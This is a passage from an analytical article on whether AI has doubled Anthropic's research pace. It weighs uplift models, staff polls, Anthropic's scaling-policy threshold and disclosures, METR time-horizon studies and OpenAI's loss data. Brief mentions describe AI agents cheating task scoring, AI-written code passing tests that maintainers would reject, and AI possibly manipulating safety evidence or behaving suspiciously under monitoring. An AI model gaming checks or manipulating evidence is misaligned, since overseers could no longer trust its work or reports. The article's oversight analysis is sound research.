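The answer seems to depend on how easily coding can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, a researcher needs code and other work in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At high values, more of one makes up for less of the other. Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way gets the most research done, which leads to two equations:

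uplift = (½ × coding speedup^(elasticity − 1) + ½)^(1/(elasticity − 1))

increase in code = coding speedup^elasticity ÷ uplift^(elasticity − 1)

The coding speedup is how many times more code a person produces per hour of coding. Setting the increase in code to eight gives these results:

| Elasticity | Coding speedup | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
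| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

(At an elasticity of exactly 1, the equations reduce to the square-root rule.)

The uplift barely changes with how easily code can replace other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is useful only alongside other work, researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free nearly all their coding time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, they spend almost the whole week coding, and a modest speedup explains the same output. Kwa points out that the near-perfect balance is partly luck, because it holds best when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to eight.

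The code count also rules out the most pessimistic case, an elasticity of zero. In that case, even instant coding could at most double a researcher's code output, because the other half of the job would take as long as before. Kwa considers an elasticity below 0.5 implausible, since it would mean that AI speeds up coding more than 23-fold and that people now spend less than 17% of their time on it.

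The same reasoning creates a problem for Cotra's squaring step. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this family of formulas to labour and research compute, and its middle case is the version that Cotra and Greenblatt use. If the elasticity between labour and research compute were 0.5 and the two had equal weight, no amount of labour could more than double algorithmic progress while research compute stayed on trend. Cotra's argument needs algorithmic progress to rise at least 2.5-fold for the overall pace to exactly double, so in that case AI's labour could not have doubled the pace without extra chips or some other cause.

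### Why some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed

Kwa's result changes little with different elasticities, but it is more sensitive to assumptions about the code. AI may help less with high-stakes code, such as the code for a large experiment. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code, AI would have to speed up low-stakes coding about 23-fold and high-stakes coding 2.8-fold to explain the numbers, which would give an overall uplift of 2.5.

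AI may also write more lines to do the same job. METR's early-2025 trial gives a rough central estimate of 1.83 times as many. Dividing by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much real code, which lowers the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was only 2.5 times the old level.

Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought Kwa had changed his mind too much because of a single measure. Rush found an uplift of 2 plausible, but gave more weight to the problems Kwa had listed. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, real output has risen only about 2.5-fold, and the square-root rule gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush was also more worried about who the figure covers. Anthropic counts everyone who merged code in the past year, so some of the increase may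 come from people who do no research.

Outsiders cannot easily test the assumption that researchers use their time well. If an engineer spends an afternoon having Claude build a tool for fun, Kwa's method treats the code as worth the time. Some of the code also goes into products such as Claude Code, which help the company earn money but do not directly improve the next model.

Other omissions could make 2.5 too low. If AI makes all other work even 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.2. Code output was also still increasing, and Kwa's rough extrapolation put it at more than ten times the old level by the end of June.

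Even so, the code figures are hard to reconcile with a tenfold uplift. By the square-root rule, coding help alone would produce that uplift only if code output had risen a hundredfold. If code output was still at eight times the old level in October, AI would have to make everything else, including meetings and deciding what to try, 12.5 times as fast. If code output had doubled again by then, everything else would have to go more than six times as fast. A speedup that large seems unlikely while judgement remains the models' weakest point.

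### How far Greenblatt's estimate was off

Greenblatt described his April estimate of 1.55 as a guess with low confidence and low precision. It concerned Claude Mythos Preview and earlier models, so it is not directly comparable with an estimate for October. But it agrees with the speedup Greenblatt expected for 2026, which Mowshowitz reports as 1.15 to 1.3. With Greenblatt's constants, that speedup corresponds to a labour uplift of about 1.4 to 2.

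METR's central estimates imply a considerably larger uplift. If AI supplies 80% of a doubling, overall progress is 1.8 times as fast as before, which requires an uplift of about 4.2 under Greenblatt's constants. In April, Greenblatt wrote that if he believed the uplift was fourfold, he would shorten his forecast for AI that matches people at AI research as a whole from five years away to about two and a half.

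He may have been surprised because he underestimated how much the models help, or because they improved faster than he expected over the summer. Research compute may also explain part of the surprise, in which case the uplift is lower. With half of Tadepalli's proposed increase in chips, Greenblatt's constants give a required uplift of about 2.8, close to Kwa's July figure.

Greenblatt also helped Cotra with the modelling in November, and Kwa used Greenblatt's exponents too, so the similarity between their three formulas is not independent evidence that the formulas are right.

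### Whether the staff polls confirm the factor of ten

Cotra's figure of ten and the staff polls' average of 12 come from different evidence, since Cotra starts with the models' test scores and the polls rely on people's impressions of their own work. If both methods were reliable, their agreement would be good evidence for an uplift of about that size.

Neither method is reliable enough for that. Under reasonable assumptions, Cotra's method can give any answer from about 2 to well over 20, so it would have roughly matched almost any figure the staff were likely to report. The polls also probably measure something different from Cotra's figure, since a vote may reflect the speed of individual tasks, while her figure covers every activity and counts only useful work.

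Kwa's 2.5 also matches the uplift that a doubling requires on Tadepalli's account. This match is no less impressive than the one between ten and 12, but the two pairs of figures can't both be right for the same researchers at the same time.

A more basic problem is that Cotra's calculation assumes AI caused the speedup. It starts with the doubling and works out how large the uplift must be if AI produced the whole doubling. If hiring, new training methods or extra chips produced half of the speedup, the necessary uplift is much smaller, and if they produced all of it, no uplift is necessary. So the calculation can't be evidence that AI was the cause.

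A low figure in the staff polls would still have been evidence against AI as the cause. People tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up, so if staff had reported that it made them only 1.5 times as fast, it would have been very hard to believe that AI had doubled the company's pace. They reported far more, which fits METR's explanation but is only weak support for it, because staff who overrate their tools would have given a high figure whether or not AI was the main cause.

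An uplift of around four fits more of the evidence than ten does. Greenblatt's constants require an uplift of about four if AI supplies 80% of a doubling and research compute stayed on trend. Kwa's method also gives four if code output stayed at eight times the old level and AI made all other work twice as fast. If the uplift is four, the staff's figure of 12 is too high by a factor of three, but an error of that size is not surprising in an emoji poll.

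## What Anthropic told the public and what its private report said

If AI doubles the pace of Anthropic's research, the company crosses a threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it adopted voluntarily. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that it had not reached a doubling, but it expressed much less certainty in a private version of the report. On November 10, it disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold.

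### What counts as a doubling

The current policy took effect on July 8, 2026. One of its thresholds concerns AI that can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. These fields include weapons and energy, but for now Anthropic assesses only AI research. Models are probably strongest in that field, and faster AI research could soon lead to the dangers in the others.

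Anthropic could cross the threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress could accelerate dramatically. METR investigated the second possibility. Anthropic sets two conditions for a dramatic acceleration. The company must "observe or expect" overall capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. Automating research or engineering must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

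Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years' worth of progress in one year. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to grow threefold a year, so effective compute grew ninefold. At double the rate, effective compute grows 81-fold a year (9 × 9). If training compute still grows only threefold, the remaining factor of 27 has to come from better algorithms, which means three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year. Cotra calculated the same threefold speedup for the case where compute and algorithms used to contribute equally. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

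The earlier rate is harder to determine. To meet the threshold, the new pace has to be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 is more lenient because it compares the recent pace with the whole trend from March 2024 to October 2025, including slow periods. If the fastest stretch of three generations ran at 17 points a year on Anthropic's index instead of the average 15, the recent 29 would be an acceleration of only 1.7. The policy also refers to the pace of "AI progress" without stating whether other developers' models count. If they do, METR's figure of 1.4 for the whole industry is more relevant, and it is far below the threshold.

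In July, Anthropic reworded the threshold to settle another ambiguity. Suppose new ideas became so hard to find that progress would have halved without AI, but AI kept it at its old pace. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic does not count this as a dramatic acceleration, because the two effects might keep cancelling out. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". It had already revised the wording once, in April.

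*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) takes METR's phrase "early warning threshold" to mean the doubling itself. Anthropic's policy has no separate, lower threshold for AI research, and a doubling would be an early warning in that it could come well before AI can replace every researcher. A March 2025 version of the policy did have two levels for AI research, and the lower one covered AI that could fully automate entry-level research work. Anthropic now writes only that it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with milder consequences.

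### What Anthropic has to do after crossing it

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop developing AI. Until February 2026, the policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

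Anthropic's own plans for this threshold are mostly about security and oversight. It would fund ambitious research into protecting its systems against the best-resourced attackers. It would keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, for suspicious behaviour by employees or the AI systems themselves, and for training that conflicts with the published principles for its models. It would examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies. Its own testers would have to get better at bypassing its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. It would report on all this, and at least one independent expert would review the reports.

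The recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that its models will not significantly help anyone cause a catastrophe, including teams backed by the most powerful states and malicious insiders with full access. Its controls should bind even the chief executive. The developer should also show that the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and treat its own evidence with suspicion, since AI may have produced much of it and could have manipulated it. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

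Anthropic calls a model that crosses the threshold "highly capable". If it has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Both cases require evidence about other companies that Anthropic may never have. Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, but crossing the threshold guarantees only more monitoring, testing and outside scrutiny.

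### Just below two

Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold first became a pressing question in August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14 and covering the company's models as of July 15, rated the risk from automated research as low. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was noticeably less confident in this rating than before, partly because its best tests had saturated. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the clearest tests no longer register improvements in the models. The case for low risk therefore had to rest more on estimates of how fast the company's research was progressing.

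In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private report was just below 2. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's figure of 1.97 came from one of the private report's leading indicators, which are measures that should show a change before it appears in finished models.

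The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. But readers could not tell from it whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97, and "not yet" makes it sound as if Anthropic had ruled out a doubling. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic has a reasonable defence of its public wording. The figure of 1.97 comes from a single indicator, and the company had reasons to think its central estimate was too high. The wording also matched the majority view, since Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July 15. Anthropic's decision to leave out the doubt is harder to defend. Publishing detailed measurements might help a competitor, but admitting that the true figure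 could plausibly be above two would have helped one very little.

Anthropic was more open in the public report about the cause of the speedup. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 acceleration, and believed that AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. METR reached much the same view in November, so the two organisations disagreed in August mainly about how to describe the size of the acceleration.

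METR found that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low and that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. These findings can both be true because the risk rating concerns the harm those models could do, while the threshold concerns how soon much more capable ones will follow. A company with harmless models could still be improving them so fast that it has little time to prepare for dangerous ones.

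### Which faults Anthropic repaired after May

The August report was Anthropic's second. METR reviewed the first, from February, and accepted its conclusion that the risk was very low, but for reasons the report did not contain. METR's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 had shown that the model could not do research independently in any key field, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

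METR published two versions of that review. The original, which METR recommends, covers the report as METR first received it. The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, covers the report with changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. In both, METR found the conclusion inadequately supported.

By August, Anthropic had fixed the most important fault, which was that it ignored any speedup short of full automation. It estimated the acceleration, compared it with a doubling, and used leading indicators, as METR had recommended. These changes made the second review possible, because METR could not have calculated 1.97 from a survey of a few employees about whether a model could replace them.

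There is less sign of improvement in how Anthropic questions its staff, since the best-known figure from October came from the emoji poll.

In its May review, METR objected that Anthropic's evidence was too thin to support a reassuring conclusion. The evidence was much better by the November review, but METR objected that the public summary was more reassuring than the evidence. Outsiders could have noticed some of the problems in February by reading the report, but not the problem in August, because only people who had read the private version knew that the estimate was so close to two.

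Who can read the private version therefore matters. Under the policy, at least 200 employees receive it without redactions, and they can object if the public version misleads. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, can demand an outside review. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes with disapproval that the Trust had not done so when the August report came out. METR got to review the section on automated research because Anthropic had agreed to the broader assessment.

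### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's statements changed a good deal over the next three months:

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Risk Report, public version | Research is significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| August | Risk Report, private version | The estimate is just below 2 and the true figure could plausibly be higher |
| September 1 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.1 | The model speeds up research in line with current trends |
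| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | The speedup is at least 1.5 |
| November 2 | First amendment to the stock-market filing | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment to the filing | The company has met the threshold |

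The September 1 statement is less reassuring than it sounds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates the risk from automated research as low, partly because the model's effect on the pace of research is "in line with current trends". But the threshold applies to the trend itself, so if the trend is already close to a doubling, continuing it is no reason to rate the risk as low. Anthropic's other reason, that the model was well below its human researchers, bears on the risk of full automation, not the risk of a dramatic acceleration.

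A company that plans to sell shares has to warn investors about risks, so Anthropic said in its original filing of October 26 that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic admitted that this had already happened. Zinner compared the versions and found the admission again on November 10. By then, Anthropic had removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

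METR published its assessment between the two amendments. A day later, Cotra concluded from the doubling METR had found over the past year that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic gave a different reason for the decision it announced on November 10. It cited what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and said explicitly that the decision was not based on what it had observed from current models.

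This explains how Anthropic could state on November 9 that its newest model had not met the threshold and on November 10 that the company had. The policy allows it to act on what it observes or on what it expects. Even so, anyone who read only the system card would have misunderstood the company's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accused Anthropic of gaslighting readers in that part of the card. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, though the company had promised to publish more soon on the overall acceleration.

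Cotra's conclusion is easier to defend as an expectation than as an observation. METR's central estimate is almost exactly two, and the policy's comparison with the fastest earlier stretch would probably lower it, so the observed data alone may well put the company slightly short of a doubling. But METR also saw no obstacle to further acceleration, and a company that is already close to double its old pace and expects to go faster has good reason to expect a doubling.

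### A threshold of two and an estimate from 1.3 to 3

METR's uncertainty makes it very hard to tell which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 but did not say how likely the range is to contain the true figure. If that likelihood is 90% and the errors are symmetrical in percentage terms, the middle of the range is 1.97 and there is a 48% chance that the true figure is above two. Raising the central estimate to exactly two would increase that chance only to 50%, so whether the estimate is just above or just below the threshold makes almost no difference to how worried anyone should be.

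With that much uncertainty, the central estimate would have to reach about 2.8 before Anthropic could be 90% sure that it had crossed the threshold. It would have to fall to about 1.4 before the company could be 90% sure that it had not. Between those values, the outcome depends on how sure the company has to be, which the policy does not specify. The policy requires only that AI plausibly made a substantial contribution to the speedup, but it also requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling. That could mean that a doubling is more likely than not or that the company is confident of one.

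The dispute over AI's share matters less here because the policy sets a low standard for the cause. A substantial share only has to be plausible, and METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% could both count as substantial.

Better data would help, but collecting it takes time. At 1.5 times the old pace, Anthropic's models would gain about 22.5 points a year on the index, and at twice the old pace, 30. On the public index, a single model's score can be off by about four and a half points in either direction. If Anthropic's index has the same error, the gap between the two paces would take seven months to exceed it. Using scores from many models shortens the wait, but the scores still arrive after the research that produced them. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators.

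Avoiding the delay is a good reason to let Anthropic act on its expectations, but outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic's forecasts are redacted, and Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which future models it means, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Anthropic could use this freedom to declare the threshold met early or to put off declaring it, and the public would have little basis for objecting.

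Declaring the threshold crossed too early would do less harm than declaring it too late. If Anthropic declares it when the true pace is 1.7 times the old one, it spends money on logs, security research and outside reviews that it would probably need soon anyway. If it waits when the true pace is 2.3 times the old one, it lacks those measures in the period they were designed for. A rule that reflected this might apply once there is, for example, a one in four chance that the pace has doubled. Under the same assumptions as before, a central estimate of about 1.7 would have been enough, and the estimate in the private August report was already higher. The lower thresholds that Anthropic has considered adding would have a similar effect, with some of the measures starting at 1.5 and the rest at two.

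It is also unclear how much the November decision requires. Anthropic plans an outside review of its Risk Reports once it meets the threshold. Its detailed guarantees include a reviewer who sees everything except what the law or the company's legal rights require it to withhold, but they apply when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold. If the company has met the threshold because of models it has yet to build, its next report might not cover any model that qualifies. That report is due by mid-February 2027. In the November 10 filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications of its decision.

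## What public models and other developers' data show

Outsiders can't read Anthropic's forecasts, but they can test the models it sells and study data from its rivals. Researchers at OpenAI and Google also use strong AI tools, so if such tools caused most of Anthropic's speedup, other developers should have sped up too. If only Anthropic sped up, a cause specific to the company, such as a late start with reasoning models, becomes more likely.

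On November 20, two weeks after the assessment, METR published its main study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The study tested skills that matter for AI research, partly on a new and harder set of tasks. It found time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

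### From task times to a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. For most tasks, it pays professionals with about five years' experience to finish as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is four.) An AI agent then attempts each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and staff check for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

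chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × log₂(time horizon ÷ task length)))

When a task is exactly as long as the time horizon, the logarithm is zero and the agent's chance of success is 50%. With a horizon of four hours and a slope of 1, an agent should succeed on 88% of one-hour tasks and 12% of 16-hour tasks. A computer searches for the horizon and slope that best fit the agent's results.

A time horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the rate can vary widely between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

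The people whose times set each task's length are also new to the task. An Anthropic researcher who knows the codebase would need less time for the same task, so a model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do 27 hours of that researcher's work.

### Why better models are harder to measure

The 50% point is easy to locate when a model fails about half of the long tasks. If it passes nearly all of them, the point lies beyond the longest task, and METR has to extrapolate. Suppose the longest tasks in a test are 20 tasks of 16 hours each, and the slope is 1:

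| Tasks passed, out of 20 | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| 16 | 42 hours |
| 18 | 73 hours |
| 19 | 123 hours |
| 20 | No upper limit |

Three more successes triple the estimate, and a few lucky runs or badly written tasks could easily produce them.

In January 2026, METR expanded its test to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took a person eight hours or more (METR 2026). Within weeks, the new version was nearly saturated too, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra attributed the wide interval partly to saturation in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

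Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 long tasks and had estimated the rest. Errors in those times flatten the fitted curve, which makes the best models' 50% time horizons look too long. METR (2026) guessed in March that correcting this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but the right correction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

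Work that takes months is also hard to grade. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score most of them, while most months-long projects involve other people, as METR (2026) noted in January. It is therefore unclear what a time horizon of several months would mean.

The harder tasks make the 27-hour figure more believable than the same figure would have been on the old test, but also harder to compare with earlier results. The best model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and reaching 27 hours 20 months later requires a doubling every 4.2 months, not every 3.6. Horizons from different sets of tasks aren't comparable enough to give a growth rate.

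### An industry-wide speedup of about 1.4

The doubling time is more useful than the 27 hours for checking METR's result at Anthropic. Since scores on the capabilities index rise roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon, halving the doubling time corresponds to doubling the pace on the index. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times for earlier periods, which can be compared with 3.6 months, or about 110 days:

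| Period | Doubling time | Speed of the 110-day pace by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average | About 210 days | 1.9 times as fast |
| 2024 | About 185 days | 1.7 |
| January to August 2025 | About 135 days | 1.2 |

METR's baseline period for Anthropic, March 2024 to October 2025, is split about equally between the last two rows. Averaging the two speeds gives a doubling time of 156 days, so the recent pace is about 1.4 times the baseline pace. METR also got 1.4 from its index when it included all developers.

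The match is less reliable than it looks, because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements. The 3.6 months may also include some of the slower progress of 2025, in which case the latest pace is faster than 1.4. Still, time horizons support a real acceleration across the industry and suggest it is smaller than Anthropic's. They don't show whether AI caused the industry's acceleration, because a model's horizon grows in the same way whether people or AI made the improvements.

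### Level with people on code, behind on judgement

On the coding and optimization tasks in the November study, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Such comparisons depend on how much each side can spend. METR (2026) observed in July that agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, because extra spending stopped helping agents sooner. The budget at which people overtake an agent is the agent's "expenditure horizon". Many definitions would count AI research as automated if agents stayed ahead of people at every budget and in every part of that research, which would be a much larger achievement than winning on a set of well-specified tasks.

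METR also included tasks without a clear right answer, and the models did worse on these. In one, the models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues found, however, that models were getting better at hard-to-score tasks.

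Designing an evaluation is part of METR's research, so this test is closer to a researcher's job than a coding puzzle is. The result is compatible with a large speedup, since Anthropic's researchers still supply the judgement, but it is a reason to doubt that research as a whole is speeding up as much as one would expect from scores on well-specified tasks.

Automatic scoring can also make models look more useful than they are. In a March experiment described in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. The growth rate is still right if that fraction stays the same as models improve, but it is too high if models are mainly getting better at satisfying the tests.

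### The earlier speedup from reasoning models

In April, Epoch AI tested for an acceleration using four measures: the public capabilities index, METR's time horizons, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, it fitted several kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted the scores of models released up to six months later. It then added one more data point and repeated the test. A very flexible curve can fit past scores closely by following their random ups and downs, but it will predict new scores badly.

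On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably. But WeirdML is probably the most like AI research of the four measures. Progress sped up on the other three, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have trained their models hardest.

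Epoch AI's finding bears on the cause of Anthropic's speedup as well as its pace, because it supports nostalgebraist's point that progress can double without AI doing the research. But Epoch AI's data stop in April 2026, halfway through the year METR studied, so they can't rule out a second acceleration caused by AI.

More recent data don't show an obvious one. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a short note METR published on December 5 about a puzzle in OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's internal measures breaks sharply from its old trend in 2026, but the public capabilities index and the MCI, an index METR used in its November study, do not.

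OpenAI, like Anthropic, has strong coding agents. If they had doubled OpenAI's pace in 2026, its models' scores should have started rising faster, as Anthropic's did. The scores didn't, which is some evidence against METR's explanation of Anthropic's speedup and fits nostalgebraist's suspicion that Anthropic was catching up with an advance OpenAI had already made. But public indexes leave out unreleased models, which provided much of METR's evidence at Anthropic. A 1.4-times speedup that built up gradually over two years could also be hard to see as a break in a noisy trend.

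### What OpenAI's loss data measure

Pretraining loss, however, did break from its trend. OpenAI released its pretraining loss figures on November 22 to support a proposal for shared limits on AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

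Loss measures how well a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next one. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, the loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, or 0.69. At 5%, the loss is 3.0, and at 100% it is zero. Averaging over a large amount of text gives the model's loss, also called log-perplexity. (Models actually predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

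*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability the models gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Even a slightly better prediction may require the model to understand much more of what a program is doing.

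OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

### Why scaling laws predict the opposite

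Standard scaling laws, the formulas researchers use to predict loss, imply that it should fall more and more slowly:

loss = floor + constant ÷ (effective compute)^exponent

The floor is the loss that remains because no model could predict some parts of the text, such as the arbitrary name someone gave a variable. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the distance between a model's loss and the floor shrinks by the same percentage each year. In a hypothetical example where loss starts 0.40 above the floor and the distance shrinks by 10% a year, loss falls by 0.040 in the first year, 0.036 in the second and 0.032 in the third.

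The formula also implies that a sevenfold acceleration is extreme. If effective compute had been growing threefold a year, it would have to grow at least 3^7-fold, or more than 2,000-fold, a year for loss to fall seven times as fast. No company can buy enough chips for that, so either OpenAI found exceptionally good new methods or its earlier pace was unusually slow.

There is good evidence for a slow start. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, as much as the earlier line falls in more than three and a half years. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss then hardly changed for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The earlier line therefore averages one quick drop and a long plateau. Dividing the new pace by one close to zero gives a very large ratio, so the factor of seven mainly shows that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled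 and then began improving again.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs little help from AI. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then use computing power it already had for larger and larger training runs. gw does not insist that this is true, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

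It is a strong candidate, because people did two years of research before the bend and OpenAI put it into practice all at once. AI may have helped to fix the problem or sped up the work that followed, but the loss figures can't show whether it did. METR was able to rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but nobody has done the same for OpenAI's. Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against training compute.

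Part of the bend could also come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have made the plateau after GPT-4 look flatter than it was. The change would not explain why loss fell in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that the sample of text is small.

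### Why loss is a poor check on the Anthropic result

Even a perfect measurement of loss would miss much of the improvement in modern models, because reinforcement learning happens after pretraining and doesn't affect loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that 22-point gap, which equals about a year and a half of progress at Anthropic's old pace, came from reinforcement learning.

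OpenAI's models have followed the opposite pattern since February, with loss falling much faster while capability scores stay on trend. In its December note, METR suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the text they generate while working on a problem. If a new model predicts text better than its predecessor but gains less from thinking at length, the two differences could roughly cancel out in its scores. METR calls this a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

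The factor of seven is evidence about the pace of one stage of training at OpenAI. Anthropic's factor of 1.9 comes from test scores, so the difference doesn't mean that OpenAI is speeding up more. Anthropic's loss curve, which the company published on December 4, would be a fairer comparison. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stressed that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company measures loss on its own data, so the shapes of the two curves can be compared but not their heights.

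The curve may be part of the evidence METR had to leave out in November. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, had no inside information but strongly suspected that the unredacted assessment contained Anthropic's loss figures. If he is right, Anthropic published this kind of data within a month of treating it as too sensitive to release.

### Whether discoveries are coming faster

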